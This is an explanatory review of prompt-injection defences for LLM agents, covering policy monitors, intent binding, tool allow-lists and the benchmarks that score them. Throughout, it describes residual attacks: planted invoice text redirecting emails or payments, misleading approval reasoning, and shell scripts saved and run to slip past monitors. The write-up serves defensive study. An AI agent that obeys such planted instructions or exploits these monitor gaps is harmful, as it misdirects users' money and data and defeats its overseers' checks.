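# Attacks that remain when LLM agents are held to a user's intent or a list of allowed actions

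## How agents are held to a user's intent

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a payment service, and acting on what they return. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and an attacker who gets a few sentences into that text can sometimes make an agent pursue goals other than the user's. One common defence is software that sits between the model and its tools and allows only the actions the user's task calls for. This stops many attacks. Those that succeed even though the software works exactly as specified are called residual attacks. For example, a permitted payment may go to the wrong payee, or private data may leave inside a message the user asked for.

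### From text to action

A clerk might ask an agent to find the September invoice from a printing firm and email it to the approver, the manager who signs off payments. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such a request starts. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the clerk's request. It may fetch background documents and reason about what to do next. Then it generates a tool call, which contains a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the running text the model works from, and the loop starts again. The clerk's request might take four calls, to search the mailbox, open the attachment, look up the approver in the staff directory and send the email. In the last call, "send email"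 is the action type, and the recipient, subject line, body and attachment are its arguments.

Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted, since nobody controls everything a tool may return. The model processes both kinds of text as one sequence, with only separators between them, so it can mistake a sentence in the invoice for one from the clerk. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, without needing access to the agent or the clerk's account. If the invoice's small print contains an instruction to forward all supplier contracts to an outside address, an agent that follows it makes a well-formed tool call with the clerk's credentials.

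A model should not be trained to ignore every instruction it finds in data, because agents need some of those instructions, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A tool's documentation, for example, changes how an agent behaves, and it should. If the clerk's company keeps a file which says that large invoices go to the finance director, a good agent follows it. They distinguish such an instruction from an attack by where it came from and how far it changes the task, because the wording alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

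### How often injection still succeeds

Developers have made much progress on the models themselves. The security firm Gray Swan AI collects attacks from public competitions, such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on sets drawn from its competitions. Anthropic did so in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the model's release, and OpenAI did so in September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

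| Reported by | Attack set | Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | early 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | early 2026 and April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | early 2026 and April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% |

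GPT-5.6 Sol has different values in the two sets of results, 20.0% and 27.0%, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%. If fifteen tries were independent, Sol's 3.1% chance of a successful attack per try would give about a 38% chance of at least one success. The actual figure is 20.0%, which means that successes are concentrated in some scenarios.

Results are similarly uneven when the attacker adapts. In coding tasks, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. For browser agents, the attack success rate was 3.70% without safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls.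 Anthropic notes that these tests favour the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries.

Tests of these defences cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent found a success rate of 0.00%, but the researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded with a targeted attack in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic, writing about an earlier model, called even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. A low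 rate matters for an agent that handles thousands of invoices a month, because an attacker gets thousands of tries.

### The policy monitor

A policy monitor is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules and permits or refuses it. It provides a second line of defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Intent binding ties an agent's permissions to the task the user states. In the invoice example, the clerk states the task, and a person or program derives a list of permissions from it: read mail from the printing firm, look up names in the staff directory, send one email. This list is the allowed-action set, and the monitor refuses everything outside it. The monitor intercepts each tool call before it reaches the tool, compares it with the list, and lets it run, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. If the call runs, its result enters the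 context and the model proposes the next one. The clerk's account may also have the right to delete mail, share folders and start payments, but the agent can do none of that during this task.

How does a monitor decide whether a call falls inside the list? Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give a clean version. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, for instance the calendar of October 2026 with "read". When the agent makes a call, the application works out which resources the call needs for each action. AC4A then subtracts the resources that the user has granted for that action, one grant after another. Write *N* for the needed set and *G*₁ to *Gₖ* for the grants. The call runs only if

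*N* ∖ (*G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Gₖ*) = ∅

for every action the call involves. A request to read the events of 15 October leaves nothing over, because October contains that day. A request to delete one of those events needs "write", for which no grant exists, so the remainder is not empty and AC4A blocks the call. This also catches honest mistakes, such as an agent that makes room for a meeting by deleting other appointments.

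The guarantee depends on several conditions. Sharma and Grossman trust each application to map its calls to the right resources, and they trust whoever grants the permissions. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design for the network company Cloudflare, also requires the software to freeze the complete request, check it, and execute that same request, so that the version that runs is the one that was checked. Rules should also be deterministic where possible. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a probabilistic check denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

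### Who writes the permissions

The developer of a phone app chooses its permissions from a fixed menu. The app does a small number of things, and an analyst can compare its code with the permissions it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that permissions for agents can't be set this way, because an agent has no fixed program and receives its task as a sentence. In their example, a programmer asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not to touch anything else in GitLab or the browser session. These permissions depend on the request, so nobody could have written them in advance.

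A developer can write permissions in advance, and no attacker's text will influence them. But the developer doesn't know the user's current task and has to allow everything the agent may ever need. The user knows the task, and AC4A gives users a dashboard for granting and withdrawing permissions. Managing permissions this way takes attention, and Silverlock warns that people who must approve every step end up clicking by reflex.

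A model can write narrow permissions quickly, and Progent, a system of allow-lists for tools, lets it do so. But the model may misread a vague request. Worse, if it has already read untrusted content when it writes the permissions, an attacker can influence what the monitor will allow. Christodorescu and colleagues show how easily this happens by continuing the GitLab example. The programmer now asks for a summary of issue 745, so the permissions must change, but the text of the page is already in the agent's context. Wiping the context first is safe but discards useful work.

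### Declared purpose and inferred intent

Vendors have started to sell intent binding as a product. In *Permission isn't purpose*, written for the data company Databricks, Sinha and Zaharia describe the version in Omnigent, an open-source system. They start from a gap in ordinary access control, which checks who is acting but never why. Their test agent checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. It also has a tool for granting other people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. An attacker writes a false audit notice into a data field. Without an intent policy, the agent grants an outsider access to the customer table and logs the grant as routine.

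With the policy in place, Omnigent checks every call against the declared purpose. It permits the read, denies the grant, and holds the dashboard post until a person approves it. The agent may draft the policy from a plain description, but a human has to approve the draft. For agents that run unattended, the owner sets the policy at design time. The running agent has no tool for editing or removing a policy, and an added policy can't override an existing denial.

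Silverlock agrees that a task should limit what an agent can do, but he objects to basing those limits on guesses about intent. He argues that inferred intent can inform a risk decision, but an attacker can influence it through the same text that misleads the agent. Permission should instead come from a template defined before the run by a person, or by a system with a person's standing authority. When a task starts, the access software keeps only the permissions allowed by all three of the template, the user's rights and the agent service's rights, then applies the data owner's rules to set the maximum for that task. The agent can ask for less, but getting more requires a new task with a new authorisation.

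The limits on what an agent may do can also tighten during the run. Silverlock's example is a finance agent that fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary for the finance team. When the agent asks for protected data, the software first closes the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support, leaving only the approved route for the summary, and then releases the data.

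The two positions are closer than they sound. Once a person has approved it, an Omnigent intent is a fixed list of tools and verdicts, which is nearly a template. Silverlock's objection is strongest against a system in which a model infers the purpose while the agent runs. It is hard to answer there, because anyone who can write into the evidence for a permission can sometimes obtain the permission. The objection also applies to Omnigent to the extent that busy people approve drafts without reading them. Sinha and Zaharia's evidence is a single attack on their own product, of exactly the type that a list of tools stops. They acknowledge that intent restricts which actions run but not what flows through the permitted ones. Silverlock likewise does not claim that every permitted output is safe.

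### Four things a check can look at

How much gets through depends on what the monitor examines. The invoice can serve again, with an attack that each check would stop.

A monitor can restrict an agent by action type. If small print in an invoice tells the agent to share the whole invoice folder with an outsider, the monitor refuses without checking the details of the call, because sharing folders is not in the set of allowed actions. Such a rule is easy to write and audit.

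**The arguments.** This time the attacker writes in the small print that the approver has a new email address, which belongs to the attacker. The agent calls "send email", which the task requires, so the call passes a check on the action type. To catch the attack, the monitor has to compare the recipient with the approvers in the staff directory. Someone must have written that rule, and it works well for values with a short list of right answers, such as a recipient, but the body of an email has no such list.

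An attacker can keep the recipient unchanged and get the agent to say in its covering note that the printing firm has changed its bank account. The approver receives the note from a colleague's address, with the genuine invoice attached, and pays the wrong account. No list of correct values for the note's body would have caught this, but a check on the source of the data could, because the account number came from outside the company.

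Information-flow tracking is designed to detect this. The software labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before an action. A value computed from several inputs takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among them. A rule could then require that the covering note contain only text derived from the clerk's request. The invoice also came from outside, but the clerk wants it sent, so the rules need endorsement, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The clerk's request endorses the file as an attachment, but not anything written in it. Declassification is the equivalent for secrecy, an explicit decision to release selected information from protected data. If the invoice shows confidential prices, somebody has to decide that the approver may see them.

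Once a model has read an untrusted document, such as an invoice, any word of it may have influenced anything the model writes afterwards. A cautious system for tracking untrusted data therefore has to mark all later output as untrusted, and it will soon refuse legitimate work. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, have the model first write the task as program code, because software can follow data through code but not through a model.

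An attacker can influence the judgement that leads to an agent's action without supplying any of the action's arguments. Suppose invoices above €10,000 go to the finance director for approval and smaller ones go to a team leader. The attacker sends an invoice for €14,000 with a sentence describing it as the second half of an order the company has already approved. Because of that sentence, the agent decides that the team leader can approve it. The agent sends the right file to a real approver, at an address from the company's own directory, with nothing suspicious in the note.

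To stop this, a monitor must check the information behind the agent's choice. It could work out the correct approver from the amount in the ledger and block the action if the agent chose someone else. A second model could review the agent's reasoning, but it may read the same misleading sentence. A rule about recipients would be better if someone had foreseen the case, but people give agents tasks because they would rather not specify every choice in advance.

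### How AgentDojo scores attacks and defences

Researchers who test such monitors mostly use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email and calendar, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has tools that read and change a simulated state, such as an outbox or an account balance. The original version contains 97 user tasks, as well as injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to a certain account. The test software pairs every user task with every injection task from the same setting, which gives 629 cases. In each case, it places the attacker's text in an email, a file or another item that the agent will encounter while doing the user's task.

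Ordinary program code then scores the run, with no model as judge. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task. For the invoice it would look in the outbox for a message to the approver with the right attachment. A second function checks whether the attacker's goal came about. From these come two figures:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached ÷ all attacked runs

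utility = user tasks completed correctly ÷ all user tasks attempted

AgentDojo reports utility with and without an attack. Attack success rate is only meaningful alongside utility, since a monitor that refuses every call scores zero on both.

Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks consist mainly of tasks that the user's request specifies in full, so a defence can score well by blocking out whatever the agent learns during the task. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, and tested eight defences on it. None combined trustworthiness, utility and speed. Some that police the agent's actions took up to three times as long as the baseline, and some refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work.

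The attack success rate depends on both the model's resistance to injected text and the monitor's strictness. If the model ignores nearly all injected text, the rate will be low even with a lax monitor. To judge the monitor alone, one has to assume that the model obeys the attacker completely and then check which actions the rules would still allow.

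## Allow-lists of tools, from single functions to a shell

The easiest monitor to judge this way checks only the names of tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, tested one called a tool filter. The model first sees only the user's request and picks the tools it expects to need, and the software removes the others for that task. If the user wants a summary of recent emails, the model keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it. An email that tells the agent to forward the inbox then has no effect, because the agent cannot send anything.

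The filter was tested on GPT-4o, which completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the tests. An attack that addressed the model and the user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 7.5% with the filter. The filter did so well because many AgentDojo tasks only require reading, while the attacks require writing or sending.

In 17% of the test cases (about 107 of 629), the tools that the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. If the model obeyed every injected instruction, the filter would stop none of these attacks, so 17% is a better guide to the filter itself than 7.5% (about 47 cases). The 7.5% figure also reflects the many cases in which GPT-4o ignored the attacker or failed to carry out the attack.

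The filter has two other weaknesses. It can't handle a task whose tools depend on something the agent has yet to read, such as a request to do whatever a colleague's email asks. It may also fail when a user gives an agent several tasks in one session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could tell the agent to wait until a later task brings back the tool the attacker needs, though AgentDojo did not test this.

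### Progent's rules over arguments

A filter that checks only tool names must either block the payment tool or allow payments to anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that also check a tool's arguments. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact recipient, an amount below a limit, a value from a list, or text that matches a pattern.

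When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the ones that forbid calls. If a forbidding rule matches, it blocks the call. Otherwise, it allows the call only if another rule permits it. No model takes part in this step, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. By default, a blocked agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can continue with that task.

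A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen anything an attacker could have written. But the requirements of many tasks become clear only as the agent works. In the running example of Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those recent emails contains an attack.

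| What the agent has just read | Change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | First policy |
| The to-do list | Add reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Wider, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack posts only to that name | Narrower, applies automatically |
| Recent emails, including the attack | Add sending email to the attacker, if the attack fools the model | Wider, needs approval |

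The model proposes these changes in two steps. It first decides whether the latest tool call could justify an update, without seeing the call's result. It goes on to read the result and draft new rules only if the answer is yes. An attacker can influence the draft, so Progent has to check whether it gives the agent any new powers.

It does this by comparing sets of calls. Write *A*(*P*) for all the tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

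*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent can't list every possible call, so it passes the question to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the old rule allowed payments up to €100 and the new one allows up to €50, no such payment exists and the change is a narrowing. If the new limit is €500, a payment of €200 is a counterexample and the change needs approval.

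Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval. It doesn't cover which calls remain in the set. After the to-do list in the example, the agent may post to anyone on Slack. If an attacker could make the model believe that the attacker's Slack name was the user's, the new rule would still narrow the set of allowed calls, so Progent would apply it without asking.

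### What the policies achieved

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On Agent Security Bench, a second set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

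These results come from a setting that approves every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. This setting is a hard test of the policies, but it doesn't test monotonic confinement, because every update took effect whatever the solver found. The protection came from how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. With updates switched off, its first policy cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

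Slightly fewer attacks succeeded when Progent refused all policy expansions than when it approved them all. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but that reviewer was assumed to be careful and would never, for example, allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few decisions to make. This matters because people readily approve frequent requests without much thought.

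Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, including requests to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Shi's team left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls a listing can just change what it says. More generally, they treat attacks that need only the permissions for the user's task as outside Progent's scope. The 1.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how common these residual attacks are.

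### Rules from a written policy

A policy derived from a request can't be more specific than the request. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't name an account, so a model that sees only the request can't write a rule that limits who gets paid.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from the organisation's written policy instead. Their system compiles it once, before any task begins, into rules that ordinary software checks at each tool call. It produced three rules for AgentDojo's bank: the agent may send money only to someone the user named or someone in the transaction history, may set a password only if the user supplied it, and may not change anything unless the user asked for a change.

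The compiler splits the policy into clauses, and a model proposes rules for each, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions. The compiler does this five times and keeps the proposals that win a majority. Software then looks for rules that could never work. For example, a retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never use any tool.

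Such structural defects were common, affecting 29 of 79 candidate rules in an airline policy. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. Some of the model's bad rules passed the structural checks, and a policy monitor that never consults a model would enforce them exactly as written. Yu and colleagues therefore also replayed the rules over records of earlier runs. One telecom rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents had made in successful runs.

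Yu and colleagues then ran NOMOS and Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was the agent throughout and also wrote Progent's policies.

| Banking tasks | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

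One system's developers ran this comparison, using only 16 user tasks. The difference in utility without attacks is not statistically significant. Progent might also have done better with a stronger model writing its policies, although Shi and colleagues had found attack success below 5% across AgentDojo with every policy-writing model they tried.

Sixteen attacks got past Progent. Nine exploited the request to pay a bill like last month, three a request to pay the bill in a certain file, and four a request for a refund to someone in the transaction history. None of these requests contains the recipient's account number, so Progent allowed the attacker's number. In the same tasks, the agent under NOMOS tried to pay the attacker 37 times, and NOMOS blocked every attempt because the account was unknown.

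NOMOS also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the file, since that account was unknown too. A rule that blocks every new account blocks new suppliers as well as thieves, so the user has to pay those suppliers some other way.

The zero in the table also leaves out some harm to users, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the injected text by paying someone the user had paid before, so the user still lost money. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the simulated users $41,250. NOMOS has a rule against changes the user did not request, but it treats any payment to a known payee as requested.

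### One entry that covers everything

Progent and NOMOS both rely on tools that each do one kind of thing. A payment tool, for example, makes payments, and its arguments are the recipient and the amount. But coding agents often have a shell, a program that accepts typed commands and runs them with its account's permissions. Through a shell, an agent can read and change files, install software, contact websites and start any other program on the machine.

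The clerk's request to email the invoice to the approver shows the difference. The small print again contains an instruction to send all supplier contracts to an outside address, and we can assume the model follows it.

Suppose first that the agent has only narrow tools. The allow-list lets it search the printing firm's mail, open the invoice, look someone up in the staff directory, and call "send email" once, with the approver as recipient and the invoice as attachment. The attacker needs the agent to open the contracts and send them to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to open the contracts, and the rule for sending email rejects both the recipient and the attachment, so the monitor can stop the attack without recognising it.

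When the agent has a shell, the allow-list has a single entry, "run a command", and its argument is a line of text. The monitor has to examine that text, because if it checks only the action type, the agent can do anything the clerk's account can do. If the monitor permits Python scripts because the agent uses one to attach the invoice and send it, it also permits a script that collects the contracts and sends them to the attacker. The monitor could inspect each script, but the agent can save the script as a file in one step and run it in the next, with a command that contains the file's name but none of its code. Banning Python wouldn't solve the problem, since many ordinary programs, including text editors, can start other programs.

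An allow-list is therefore only as strong as its widest entry. Write *E*(*r*) for everything the agent can bring about through entry *r*. A list with *k* entries permits

*E*(*r*₁) ∪ *E*(*r*₂) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*rₖ*)

and if one of these sets already contains nearly everything the account can do, tightening the other entries changes almost nothing.

The same problem weakens the guarantees of more careful monitors. AC4A compares the resources a call needs with those the user has granted, so someone has to work out what the call needs, which is easy for a calendar function but often impossible for a script. Progent's monotonic confinement limits the set of allowed calls but not their effects. If the rules let an agent edit a script and run it, the agent can change what the script does without changing the rules, and the solver would correctly find no expansion in the set of allowed calls.

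### INFUSE's test of monitors on a shell

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for an agent whose only tool runs one shell command per turn inside an isolated container. The agent gets 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files. The benchmark has 56 attacks, planted in places a coding agent would normally look, including project files, settings and program output. Across 19 models without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, according to a model that judged the records of the runs.

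Nguyen and colleagues then adapted two monitors to the shell. For Progent, they broke each command down into the programs it starts and the places it sends or writes data, and blocked anything not on an allow-list derived from the user's task. The second monitor, a "CaMeL-style" gate, derives a fixed policy from the user's request and checks where each command would send or write data. It is based on CaMeL's idea of fixing the permitted flow of data before the agent reads anything untrusted, but it leaves out CaMeL's interpreter, which replaces the agent's normal loop and executes the plan step by step.

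They ran five models on 200 combinations of task and attack per arm, and used the same combinations without a defence as a baseline. Utility figures are missing for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent port | Utility: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
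| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither monitor reduced attacks by an amount that could be distinguished from chance. The only clear change was an increase in attacks for Sonnet under the Progent port. The Progent port also reduced the utility of three models by between 64% and 75%. Nguyen and colleagues apply these conclusions only to their own shell-level adaptations, not to every version of Progent or CaMeL.

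With 200 cases per arm, most of the rates are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a drop as large as the one Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo would have shown up.

A more serious difficulty is how INFUSE counts success. AgentDojo's software checks whether the attacker's goal came about, whereas INFUSE's judge reads the record of the run and counts an agent as compromised if it adopts the attacker's instruction as part of its task. The guidelines for the human annotators who checked the judge explicitly include unsuccessful attempts. A monitor acts after the model has decided what to do, so it could block every harmful command and still leave this score unchanged.

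Shi and colleagues had the same problem with one AgentDojo attack. The software counted the attack as successful if the attacker's call appeared in the record, even when Progent had blocked it, so they corrected those results by hand. INFUSE has a second measure, based on physical traces such as altered files, which would test a monitor more fairly, but the published comparison of the two monitors uses the judge.

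The judge is also fairly unreliable. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 24 of the 60 cases in which the labellers thought the agent had complied with the attack. The counting rule also favours defences that act on the model's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, had 55% fewer compromised runs than the ordinary model at the smaller of two sizes and 74% fewer at the larger. These results are good evidence that the training helps, but they don't show that it prevents harm better than a monitor does.

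I would therefore put more weight on the utility losses in the table and on the kinds of attack tested. The comparison used 20 attacks, none of which tries to steal data. Several make small changes to files that a coding agent may have good reason to edit. One pins a library to an old version with a known security hole, and another quietly lowers a package's version number. If the user has asked the agent to sort out the project's libraries, the agent has to write to the file that lists them. An allow-list must permit that write for the task to succeed, which also allows the agent to write the wrong version number.

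### Narrower tools and sandboxes

Instead of giving an agent an unrestricted shell, a developer could provide functions such as "edit a file in this project", "run the tests" and "install a package from this list". A monitor can check the arguments to each function, so Progent's rules could again use them to restrict what the agent does.

Some evidence supports this. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against their shell agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with structured tools. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. But these products can also run shell commands, and they differ from the original agent in more than their tools. A lower success rate was also likely because the test repeated only attacks that had already worked once. Some of the runs also used GPT-4o-mini, which accomplished little of anything, completing 20.5% of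 its tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI.

Narrow tools are also harder to build for programming than for banking. A bank can list the operations its customers need, but a programmer wants an agent to run software that didn't exist when the developer designed the tools, often because the agent has just written it. Even a tool that only runs tests can run any program if the agent can edit the tests. To keep the tool narrow, the developer has to block those edits, which prevents the agent from doing a large part of a programmer's job.

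A sandbox lets the agent run arbitrary programs but restricts what those programs can reach. The operating system can hide the clerk's contracts, withhold passwords and block outside connections whichever command the agent uses, so the monitor no longer has to interpret Python code. In the invoice example, a sandbox that contains only the invoice and can reach only the company's mail service would stop the theft of the contracts through the shell, provided that the mail service restricts the recipient.

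How much a sandbox limits the agent again depends on the task. An agent without a network connection can't download a missing library or consult a remote service, and allowing connections to selected domains creates new ways for data to leak. A sandbox also can't protect the work the agent hands back. INFUSE ran every attack in a container with restricted network access, but a weakened setting or an outdated library remains in the project when the user takes it out of the container.

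An agent can keep broad tools while a defence checks its dangerous calls more closely. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested this in *LivePI* on OpenClaw, an agent they installed on a real server with a browser, email, chat, files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without their defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The defence filters incoming text, checks each tool call before it runs, and can hold a suspicious call for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it intercepted every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work.

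This is a much better trade-off than the Progent port achieved on INFUSE, and it suggests that a monitor can still be useful when tools are broad. However, Zhao and colleagues designed the defence around the attacks in their own benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. A fair test would use attackers who know the rules and look for a harmful command that the rules allow.

Even with narrow tools, strict rules can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues found that one of their compiled rules never took effect because it checked an argument that the Slack tools don't have. They replaced it with a broader rule that checks whether the user named the target of each change. The agent had carried out the attack in 15 of 105 runs, and with the new rule it did so in none. But the share of tasks it completed when there was no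 attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on a name or address it finds while reading.

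## Approved requests with the wrong recipient or object

Progent and NOMOS check whether an agent may make a given call. The check only helps if the call that runs is the one they checked, as Silverlock requires. Otherwise, an agent under an attacker's control can get approval for one recipient and send to another. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that closes this gap.

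### Approving one exact request

Their running example is also an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver. The model proposes only an action type and its inputs. A gateway, which is ordinary software outside the model's control, adds the user's identity, the session and anything else that determines what the action will do, such as the channel and the version of the invoice. The complete request is

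*ρ* = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context)

where the intent is the action type. The gateway writes these fields out in a fixed format, Canon(*ρ*), and uses a secret key *k* to compute a fingerprint:

*h* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, Canon(*ρ*))

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output changes if any character of the input changes, and nobody can compute it without the key. The policy engine checks the request against its rules and returns a signed decision that contains *h*.

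A separate program, the executor, is the only component that can reach the email service. Before it carries out a request, it recomputes the request's fingerprint and checks that it matches the approved one. It also checks that the signature is valid, that the approval is recent and unused, and that the user has confirmed the action if the rules require it. If any check fails, it does nothing. The fingerprint check fails if the agent changes the recipient after approval. It also fails if someone replaces the invoice file, because the request includes the file's version.

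Ma and Schmid prove that an attacker who fully controls the agent can get an unapproved or repeated request past the executor with a probability of at most

Adv + *ε*

where Adv is the chance of forging the policy engine's signature and *ε* is the chance that two different requests share a fingerprint. Both are negligible with standard cryptography. The proof assumes that the fixed format contains every field that can change the effect of the action, and that no other route to the email service exists. If a developer left out the file version, an attacker could swap the file without changing the fingerprint.

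Ma and Schmid then attacked the executor without a model in between. They altered the recipient, channel or text after approval, reused old approvals, moved approvals between sessions and users, and tampered with signatures. The executor refused all 25 of these requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones. In a separate payment test, it blocked a change of recipient, a forged approval, a repeated payment and a change of amount from $100 to $10,000. All four went through with the executor's checks switched off.

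These tests cover requests that someone tampers with after the policy engine has approved them. They don't include a request whose recipient was already wrong when the model proposed it. One of the four legitimate requests was a second message to a different recipient, which the executor rightly accepted because it had its own approval.

### Four successful attacks on AgentDojo

Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases and 97 ordinary tasks. For comparison, they ran the defences DRIFT, IPIGuard and Faramesh with the same model. DRIFT and IPIGuard constrain the agent's plan from within the agent's own software, and Faramesh authorises actions before they run. They also adapted Progent and CaMeL to the same cases.

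| System | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 47.7% | 60.8% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Progent | 3.82% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 31.0% | 29.9% |

Four of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw (0.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17% to 1.62%). Attacks succeeded 15 times against DRIFT, and the difference is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.018). When Ma and Schmid repeated the SecureClaw run with the same settings, only one attack succeeded, so the exact count is not very informative.

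All these runs used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Ma and Schmid tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Agent Security Bench, and none of the 2,000 attacks on each model succeeded. They did not repeat the AgentDojo runs with these newer models.

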